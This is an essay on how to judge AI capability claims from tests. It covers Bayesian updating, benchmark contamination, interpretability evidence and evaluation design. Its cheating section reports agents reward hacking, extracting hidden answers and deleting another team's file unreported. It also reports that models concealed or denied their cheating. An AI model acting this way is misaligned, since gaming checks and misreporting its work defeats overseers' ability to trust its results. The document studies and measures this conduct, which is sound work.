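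People who start with different estimates will react differently to the same results. The next table continues the invented example with a model that passes two independent fresh exams.

| Estimate before any exam | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

The people who started at 5% and 50% were 45 percentage points apart. After one pass they are 59 points apart, even though both updated correctly. After the second pass, the gap shrinks to 21 points. So a result can leave two people further apart than before without either of them being stubborn.

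Someone who starts at a 0% chance that an AI has an ability will stay there whatever the tests show, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A person who presumes the ability is absent can learn from tests only if that presumption is a low starting estimate rather than a certainty.

### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio, so it would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false. Someone who gives a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach 50% and about 19,000 to reach 95%. A pass on one fresh exam, with its ratio of 8, falls far short of both. But ordinary evidence can add up to extraordinary evidence if the pieces are independent.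 Five independent passes have a combined ratio of 32,768, which would bring this person to 97%.

Making the test harder doesn't always help. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone leaked the questions or that the scoring program has a bug, and that in either case the model would pass whether or not it had the ability. Then an incapable model has at least a 1% chance of passing, however hard the questions are, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. A person who started at 1 in 1,000 would end up at 9% at most. To convince this person, a developer would do better to find a different kind of test, with different ways of going wrong, than to write harder questions for the same one.

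A claim is no less probable for being important, though people sometimes call a claim extraordinary because it would matter a great deal if it were true. A claim can also stop being extraordinary. In 2020, someone could reasonably have given very low odds that some company's next language model would solve an open problem in mathematics. After OpenAI's ten results in the summer of 2026, the same claim about OpenAI's next model is fairly ordinary, and someone who denied it would need strong evidence.

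### Repeating the same test

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the ability, one result doesn't help us predict the other. Asking the same question twice usually breaks this condition. If a model passed the fresh exam because someone had leaked the answers, it will pass again tomorrow for the same reason. The second pass is then at least as likely without the ability as with it, so the doubter's estimate should not rise above 67%. Multiplying by 8 again would raise it to 94%, and doing so for each of ten passes would make the doubter nearly certain, even though one leak could explain all ten.

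Repeating a question helps rule out the possibility that an incapable model passed by guessing, because few models will guess correctly 20 times in a row, but it doesn't help rule out memorization. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use Bayesian methods to measure the uncertainty that arises because a model can respond to one prompt in different ways. This helps estimate how often the model succeeds on that prompt, but even a very precise estimate may not show why it succeeds. Asking different questions from the same benchmark may not rule out memorization either, since a leak may have exposed all of them.

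### The same result from a person and from a model

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that behavior is weaker evidence about how a language model does a task than about how a person does it. Cognitive science, neuroscience and evolutionary biology have narrowed down how a person might plausibly solve a problem. Researchers know much less about the methods a model may have learned, so a model's correct answer has more possible explanations.

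Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law graduate and a model both pass a bar exam. Before the exam, we gave each a 20% chance of being good at legal reasoning. Either would have an 80% chance of passing if good at it. A graduate who was bad at it would have only a 5% chance, because hardly anyone can memorize enough past questions. A model that was bad at it might have a 50% chance, because it could have memorized them. The pass should raise our estimate to 80% for the graduate but only 29% for the model.

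The talk also covered auxiliary factors, which affect performance but are not part of the ability. In people these include attention, motivation and the limits of working memory, and psychologists know roughly how much each one matters. In language models they include the format of the prompt and how the software splits text into tokens, and their effects are harder to predict. A tester who doesn't know whether such a factor affected the result has to average over the possibilities.

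Suppose a capable model passes a test 90% of the time if the prompt's format suits it and 20% of the time if it doesn't, while an incapable model passes 10% of the time in any format. If the tester knows that the format suits the model, a failure divides the odds that the model is capable by nine, and a pass multiplies them by nine. If the tester doesn't know, and the format is equally likely to suit the model or not, a capable model passes 55% of the time overall. A failure then only halves the odds, and a pass multiplies them by 5.5.

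The talk concluded that evidence from inside a model can distinguish between explanations where behavior can't. This seems right for some questions, but the disadvantage of behavioral evidence comes from a lack of background knowledge, which researchers can acquire. They can also test a model in ways they can't test a person, such as by asking it a question in ten thousand different ways without it remembering the earlier attempts. And the talk's argument was about the computations behind a performance, but a law firm that only wants to know whether a model can draft its standard lease could learn most of what it needs by having lawyers check a few hundred leases.

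### Whether behavior is enough

*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) attributes to Alan Turing the view that behavior is all the evidence anyone needs. In 1950, Turing proposed that we treat a machine as thinking if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. He argued that we can't observe other people's inner states either, so we have no principled reason to demand access to a machine's.

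In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues also argued from behavior. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concluded that some AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They also criticized skeptical hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", always predicting failure just beyond what models can do.

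By Bayes' rule, a skeptic whose theory gave a model a 10% chance of passing a test should have less confidence in that theory if the model passes. A skeptic who responds only by predicting failure on the next test is ignoring the result. But a skeptic who said in advance that the model would pass by memorizing the answers has nothing to retract, and a test with new questions can check that theory.

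Konigsberg replies to Turing that we judge other people on much more than their behavior. When someone tells us they are in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system like ours, learned as a child what pain is, and evolved as we did. We know none of this about a machine. He also cites a 1981 argument by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined an enormous table containing a suitable reply to every possible input. A machine using the table would behave just like an intelligent person but would only be looking things up.

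Block's table shows that no amount of good conversation can logically guarantee that a system is reasoning. The table is a much weaker reason to doubt a real model, because nobody could build one that large. A hypothesis that predicts a result perfectly can still be very improbable if its prior probability is close to zero. A far more plausible hypothesis is that the model has memorized part of a test, or has found a shortcut that works on most of it.

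*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper about whether AI systems have cognitive abilities in the human sense, suggests a way to look for such shortcuts. Researchers build a system that nobody would credit with the ability being tested and see whether it gets the same score. If it does, a system can easily pass without the ability, so a pass is weak evidence.

A well-chosen behavioral test can also show whether a model is relying on a shortcut. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. They predicted the next turn almost perfectly, which suggested that they had learned a map of the city. But when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, performance collapsed, and a map reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets. The researchers could tell from behavior alone that the models didn't have a coherent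 map, because they tested a case where having one would make a difference.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers on a test while one uses a robust method and the other a brittle shortcut. Without looking inside, testers may not find out which model uses the shortcut until it fails in use. The survey still calls behavioral tests essential because they are fast, cheap and easy to run at scale. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioral research can also guide the study of models' inner workings, since it lets scientists specify exactly which behavior they want to explain before they search for the mechanism.

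### Unhuman methods

Researchers who look inside a model may find that it solves a problem in a way no person would. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against dismissing the model's ability for that reason. They call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which they define as treating any substantial difference from human strategy as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality, even when the model performs at least as well as people.

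Their example is addition. A model that relies on a giant table of memorized sums can't add, because it would fail on any sum that isn't in the table, but a model that has learned a general procedure can, even if the procedure is nothing like the one children learn at school. In their view, an ability depends on how general and flexible the computation is, not on how closely it resembles ours.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers should use human abilities as a guide to what to look for in models, not as conditions that a model must meet. Someone might object that human thinking is the only sensible standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that humans wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start by comparing models with ourselves. But if the definition of an ability included the physical material that carries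 it out, machines would lack that ability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Real models often fall somewhere between the table and the general procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study which found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each handle a narrow pattern of numbers. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to conclude that these models can't add just because people add differently, but it is reasonable to predict that they will make mistakes on sums the rules handle badly, because anyone can test that prediction. An unfamiliar method is also a good reason to test the model on a wider range of sums before trusting it. We have centuries of experience with how people add and know roughly where they go wrong, but we have no such record for a method that somebody discovered last year.

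### Looking inside Claude

One disputed ability is reasoning silently, by working through intermediate steps without writing them down. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might answer "Paris" either by first working out that the country is France and then recalling its capital, or by going straight from the question to a memorized answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, provides evidence from inside the network. A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which every layer updates. Anthropic's researchers wanted to find which patterns in these vectors stand for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector in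 a middle layer would affect the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the lens for that layer is the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

over many positions and 1,000 prompts. The model's own output step then converts the result into a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a certain word in one prompt by accident. A pattern that makes the word more likely across many prompts probably represents the concept. Anthropic describes these concepts as what the model "could talk about, if asked".

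In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens often found concepts that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. While the model counted to five, for instance, the lens found "halfway" and "done." But the lens might find a concept even if the model doesn't use it.

The researchers therefore suppressed the patterns that the lens had identified. The model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with complex reasoning that it had to do internally. They also replaced the pattern for one concept with the pattern for another partway through the network, and found that changing an intermediate step could change the final answer.

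These results would be surprising if the model always went straight from the question to a memorized answer, so they support the claim that it can reason silently. Suppressing part of the network could also have damaged it more generally, but then its fluency should have suffered too. The experiments show less about how well the model reasons, which researchers still need to measure by counting how many hard problems it gets right.

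The researchers acknowledge that the lens has limits. It captures the model's internal concepts only approximately, and in its basic form it finds only those that correspond to a single token. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. The main experiments were on a model from 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable ones.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody had told it the rules or shown it a board, but researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they edited this representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. They also found that the simplest way to describe the squares in the representation was as "mine" and "yours", rather than the "black"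 and "white" a person might have looked for.

Such evidence is still scarce for the models and abilities that most people argue about. Researchers need access to a model's parameters to collect it, so outsiders mostly study small models on narrow tasks, and developers study their own largest models in ways that are hard for others to replicate. For agents, whose abilities may depend on the harness as well as the model, *Agentic Large Language Models* found almost no such evidence. A customer deciding whether an agent can manage hotel bookings will have to rely on how it behaves.

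## When does success on a test show the ability?

Anyone who relies on a model's test score needs to think of ways the model could have got it without having the ability, and then find a test that can distinguish those explanations from the ability itself. Psychologists have more practice at this than AI researchers. One of their standard examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people watching him.

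### Cues

In 1904, a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers first suspected a hoax, but Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

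In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to learn when to stop tapping. The questioners didn't know they were giving him a signal, and Pfungst couldn't hide his own even when he tried. To discover this, Pfungst had to remove the signal and keep everything else the same. Another thousand sums asked in the usual way would not have revealed it, because the signal would have been there every time.

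Written tests can also contain cues, such as the shared words that BERT relied on in tests of logical inference. BERT had scored about 84% on a standard test. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) controlled for shared words with 30,000 newly generated pairs of sentences. Every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, but the second followed from the first in only half the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT was nearly always right when the second sentence followed and usually wrong when it didn't.

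A tester can also remove the information a capable solver would need and see whether the score falls to chance. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to. For example, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a 2021 experiment with RoBERTa, a model that had scored over 80% on this test in some cases. Researchers altered the sentences until they made no sense and a person could only guess. Guessing would give 50%, but RoBERTa still got at least 60%, so some answers must have been predictable from the words alone, perhaps because roofs, for instance, get repaired more often than trees.

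The method also works on models newer than BERT and RoBERTa. Mitchell and her colleagues used a version of it on o3, an OpenAI model that had scored 87.5% on a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids of colored squares before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. They gave o3, two other models and some people a simpler set of puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The rest of the time, the models stated a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was about.

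This is weaker evidence than Pfungst's, because a model may not apply the rule it states. New puzzles on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers would provide better evidence. But the experiment shows that counting correct grids can overstate how often a model has found the concept.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model may also do well because the test was in its training data. Researchers can check for this by writing a new test that is just as hard and comparing the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a popular set of math word problems for schoolchildren. They had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger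 for models that were better at reproducing the text of the old problems, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But the best models of the time showed little or no gap, and even those with large gaps could solve many of the new problems, so memorization did not account for most of what the models could do.

By 2026, contamination had helped end the use of a major benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The projects are public, so the human programmers' fixes are too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

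OpenAI began to suspect that GPT-5.2 remembered some of the benchmark's answers, partly because the model had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter anyway, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, while the best score by any model had risen only 6 percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A few dozen remembered answers could therefore make a large difference when comparing leading models.

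OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the official fix, and 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three target models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

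This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points it gained them. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't publish a comparison with equally hard new problems like the one in the GSM1k paper. An 80% score on this benchmark is therefore an unreliable measure of skill, though the models may still have been able to fix bugs.

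OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer signs of memorization. It withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken. Some tests rejected correct fixes. Others could let an incomplete fix pass, which human reviewers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems.

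The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems were broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The top model must then have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the tests were too weak, because it guessed the unstated requirements, or because it had found the answers somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

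### Cheating

A model can copy an answer during the test instead of memorizing it beforehand. AI researchers call this cheating, or reward hacking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is against the rules or outside the scope of the task. The institute uses the word without implying that the model means to deceive anyone. Older benchmarks gave models few chances to cheat, since a model answering multiple-choice questions can only pick an answer. Agents can search the web, read files and run code, so they have many more ways to get a good score without doing the task.

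In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often different models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

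| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, so a success by Gemini 3.8 Flash needs much more checking than a success by GPT-6.2 Astra.

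Cheating rates on one test don't reliably predict rates on another. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. But when AISI gave five models hacking challenges, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat more often than Sol, in 14.1% of runs against 12.6%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. METR thinks the exact wording of the prompt and instructions can affect how much a model cheats. To correct a score for cheating, evaluators therefore have to check the runs behind it rather than subtract a rate measured on different tasks.

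Checking for cheating can change a result a great deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

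METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on what testers do with the cheating they find. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Some of Sol's attempts involved cheating. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

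| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a success is clearly wrong if the claim is that the model can do the work. But counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR concluded that none of the three resulting numbers was a robust measurement. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

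Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and that they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often left the cheating out of their written reasoning too. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. AISI uses another model to search the records of each run and has people review the records behind its published results. It believes that no successful cheating has affected those results, but acknowledges that its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

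Testers can also design an evaluation to expose cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, describes benchmarks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic deliberately made impossible, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Testers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. The company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. This is the same kind of control Pfungst used, and it doesn't require anyone to guess what the model was doing.

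### A narrower ability than the claim

Even when a model answers new questions without cheating, its results may show less than its developer claims. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

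The guide distinguishes criteria, such as arithmetic accuracy, which people can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they can't. Getting nearly all of a large set of sums right is strong evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but weak evidence that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Companies have used scores on tests like this to claim that their models have "graduate-level reasoning". The questions may be good and the claim may be true, but choosing among prepared answers is only a small part of what a graduate student does.

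Benchmarks often leave open whether a high score shows the ability they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or safety, whose definitions researchers dispute. A high score can't establish whether a model reasons if the benchmark's designers haven't decided what they mean by reasoning. The review also found that only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models.

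Success on a test may not show the ability if people disagree with the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on topics such as irony, morality and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was labeled "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A perfect score on this test would show that a model can predict the labels, but not that it understands supportiveness as most people do.

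Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level performance, which means being right as often as people are, from human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes and being unsure about similar things. A good score can show the first without the second. Hardly anyone needs human-like performance for proving theorems, but someone who wants to use a model in place of human volunteers in a psychology experiment does.

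### The best of many attempts

A developer can also get a misleading score by choosing which result to publish. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, all equally good, and each has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. If every version takes the same 100-question test, the scores will differ by luck, and the highest will be about 69% on average. Publishing only that score would make the model look about 9 points better than it is, even though nobody cheated. If the winning version took a new test, it would score about 60%.

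Chatbot Arena is a popular website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck could affect a rating, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, and their ratings differed by 17 points.

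Choosing among versions that really differ causes another problem, because the version with the best score may not be the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta advertised the second-place Chatbot Arena ranking of a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customized for conversation. The version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

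The operators also defended private testing, arguing that any company could submit several versions and that it isn't unfair to one company if another chooses to test more. They are partly right, since trying many versions and keeping the best is a normal way to improve a product. The problem is using the same test to choose the version and to report how good it is. A developer can avoid this by retesting the chosen version on new questions and saying how many versions it tried.

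### From an olympiad score to expert-level reasoning

One argument that an AI system has expert-level mathematical reasoning is that it reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Several other explanations of the score are fairly easy to dismiss. The problems were new, so the system could not have memorized their solutions. Contestants have to write full proofs, which leaves much less room for lucky guesses and word cues than multiple choice does. Cheating and selection are harder to dismiss, because the companies ran the systems themselves and the organizers couldn't check for human help.

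If the companies' accounts are accurate, the system solved five hard problems that it hadn't seen before. We can also reasonably infer that it could solve many other olympiad problems of similar difficulty, given as much computing. An olympiad has only six problems, so a developer could strengthen this inference with little extra work by running the same system on new problems from other competitions and reporting every result.

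An olympiad gold medal is much weaker evidence of expert-level reasoning than of the ability to solve olympiad problems. Every olympiad problem has a known solution that a person can find in a few hours. Professional mathematicians often don't know whether a statement is true, have to decide which questions are worth asking, and may work on one for years. A medal is better evidence of a teenager's promise as a mathematician than of an AI system's, because we know how the careers of earlier teenage medalists turned out.

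Stanford HAI uses almost the same example and argues that expert-level reasoning also requires "common sense, adaptability, metacognition" (thinking about one's own thinking), and more. That may be too strict. Someone who says a system reasons about mathematics like an expert probably doesn't mean that it has common sense about anything else. But an olympiad score can't support the claim alone, as the guide says. A developer making the claim in 2026 could point to systems that had solved open research problems, which is closer to what experts do.

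### Which shortcuts a tester has to rule out

Defenders of AI systems can reply that no human exam rules out every possible shortcut. A student may pass a history exam because a cousin guessed the questions, or because the correct answers tended to be the longest. We still accept that most people who pass know some history. If critics may reject any score because the model might have used an unidentified shortcut, no score could satisfy them.

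This is a good reply to a critic who says only that there might be a shortcut, but not to one who names a likely shortcut and a way to check for it. Exams for people have controls too. Schools write new questions each year, ban phones and check identity cards because they know how students cheat. Models can take different shortcuts, so their tests need different controls. A coding benchmark has to guard against a model having memorized the fixes to hundreds of software bugs, which an exam for programmers may not need to do because few students could memorize that many.

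Critics sometimes attribute a model's success to a shortcut they describe too vaguely to test. Mitchell lists "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, among the reasons why scores can mislead. A model doing this works out an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, without the more general ability the test is meant to measure. This can happen, but people also solve new problems by adapting old solutions, so the critic should say how much a question must differ from the training examples for the method to fail. A tester can then ask such questions, and if the model answers them too, its method is more general than the critic thought.

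Psychologists hold research on people to the same standard. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet climb a hill to one that pushed it back down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber had bounced up and down after being helped, and found that babies tended to choose whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the second group's puppet show might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. Then 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more babies, and in 2024 they reported no significant preference for the helper. The researchers had to answer the explanation about bouncing, but they didn't have to rule out every conceivable explanation.

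## When does failure on a test show that the ability is missing?

A model can fail a test of something it is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for the mistake of assuming that a failure always means the ability is missing. Psychologists try not to make this mistake about people or animals. A student who can't solve an equation in her head may be able to solve it with pen and paper. An animal that sees a mark on its body in a mirror and leaves it alone may recognize itself but not mind the mark. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models often look for hidden reasons behind a success but rarely behind a failure.

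By Bayes' rule, a failure is strong evidence against an ability only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. Anyone making an inability claim (a claim that a model can't do something, or does it less often than a stated rate) therefore has to ask what else could have caused the failure.

### Obstacles that can hide an ability

One common obstacle is an auxiliary demand, a skill that a test requires in addition to the one it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf take their example from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who in 2024 compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. One test showed the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which sentence was better. The other checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, which doesn't require the separate skill of answering questions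 about grammar.

A model may also fail because the test allows it too little computation. It can't solve many multi-step problems if it has to answer immediately, but it may solve them if it can write out the steps first. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that could repeat its internal processing as many times as they allowed, without writing anything. They gave it a sentence with a missing word, about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model favored "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The model itself hadn't changed, so its early mistake didn't show that it was unable to answer correctly.

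The third obstacle is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 plus 5 is 2). The network developed a general method while it still held memorized answers to its training questions, and those answers interfered with its results on new questions until further training removed them. Until then, a tester who saw only the network's answers could not have known that it contained a method for solving the questions it got wrong.

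### Grammar and shuffled alphabets

Two disputes about older models concerned obstacles like these. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match a verb to a distant subject in sentences with nested clauses. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", for instance, "are" has to agree with "keys". People did better than the models on the hard sentences. But Millière and Rathkopf report that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.

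In 2023, Lampinen gave models a few worked examples before testing them, to match the training that people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. The examples might have taught the models the skill, but the training might also have taught it to people, so this possibility can't justify concluding that only people had the ability. Today's models would be unlikely to do worse on this test, since they routinely write long documents full of nested clauses, although ordinary writing seldom nests clauses as deeply.

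The other dispute was about analogies. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problems. In one kind, the task was to work out that if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models similar problems with the alphabet shuffled, and the models' scores fell. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

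Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to count too, but that it hinders them less, especially if they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. Webb's group seems right that counting isn't part of analogy. But Lewis and Mitchell's result is still evidence against the broader claim that the models of 2023 could solve such problems in any alphabet without help.

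Models in 2026 usually reason in steps before they answer, and many can run code, so they should rarely fail because they can't count. A low score on the shuffled-alphabet test would now be better evidence that a model has trouble with analogies. On the visual puzzles that Mitchell and her colleagues later used, o3 and other models still stated the intended rule less reliably than people did.

### Apple's puzzles

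A much more public dispute began when Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that leading reasoning models failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers chose puzzles because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules and use a program to check every move.

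The test used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two groups of checkers on a line, and in Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

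Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that didn't use extended reasoning. The versions without it did about as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their token limits. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

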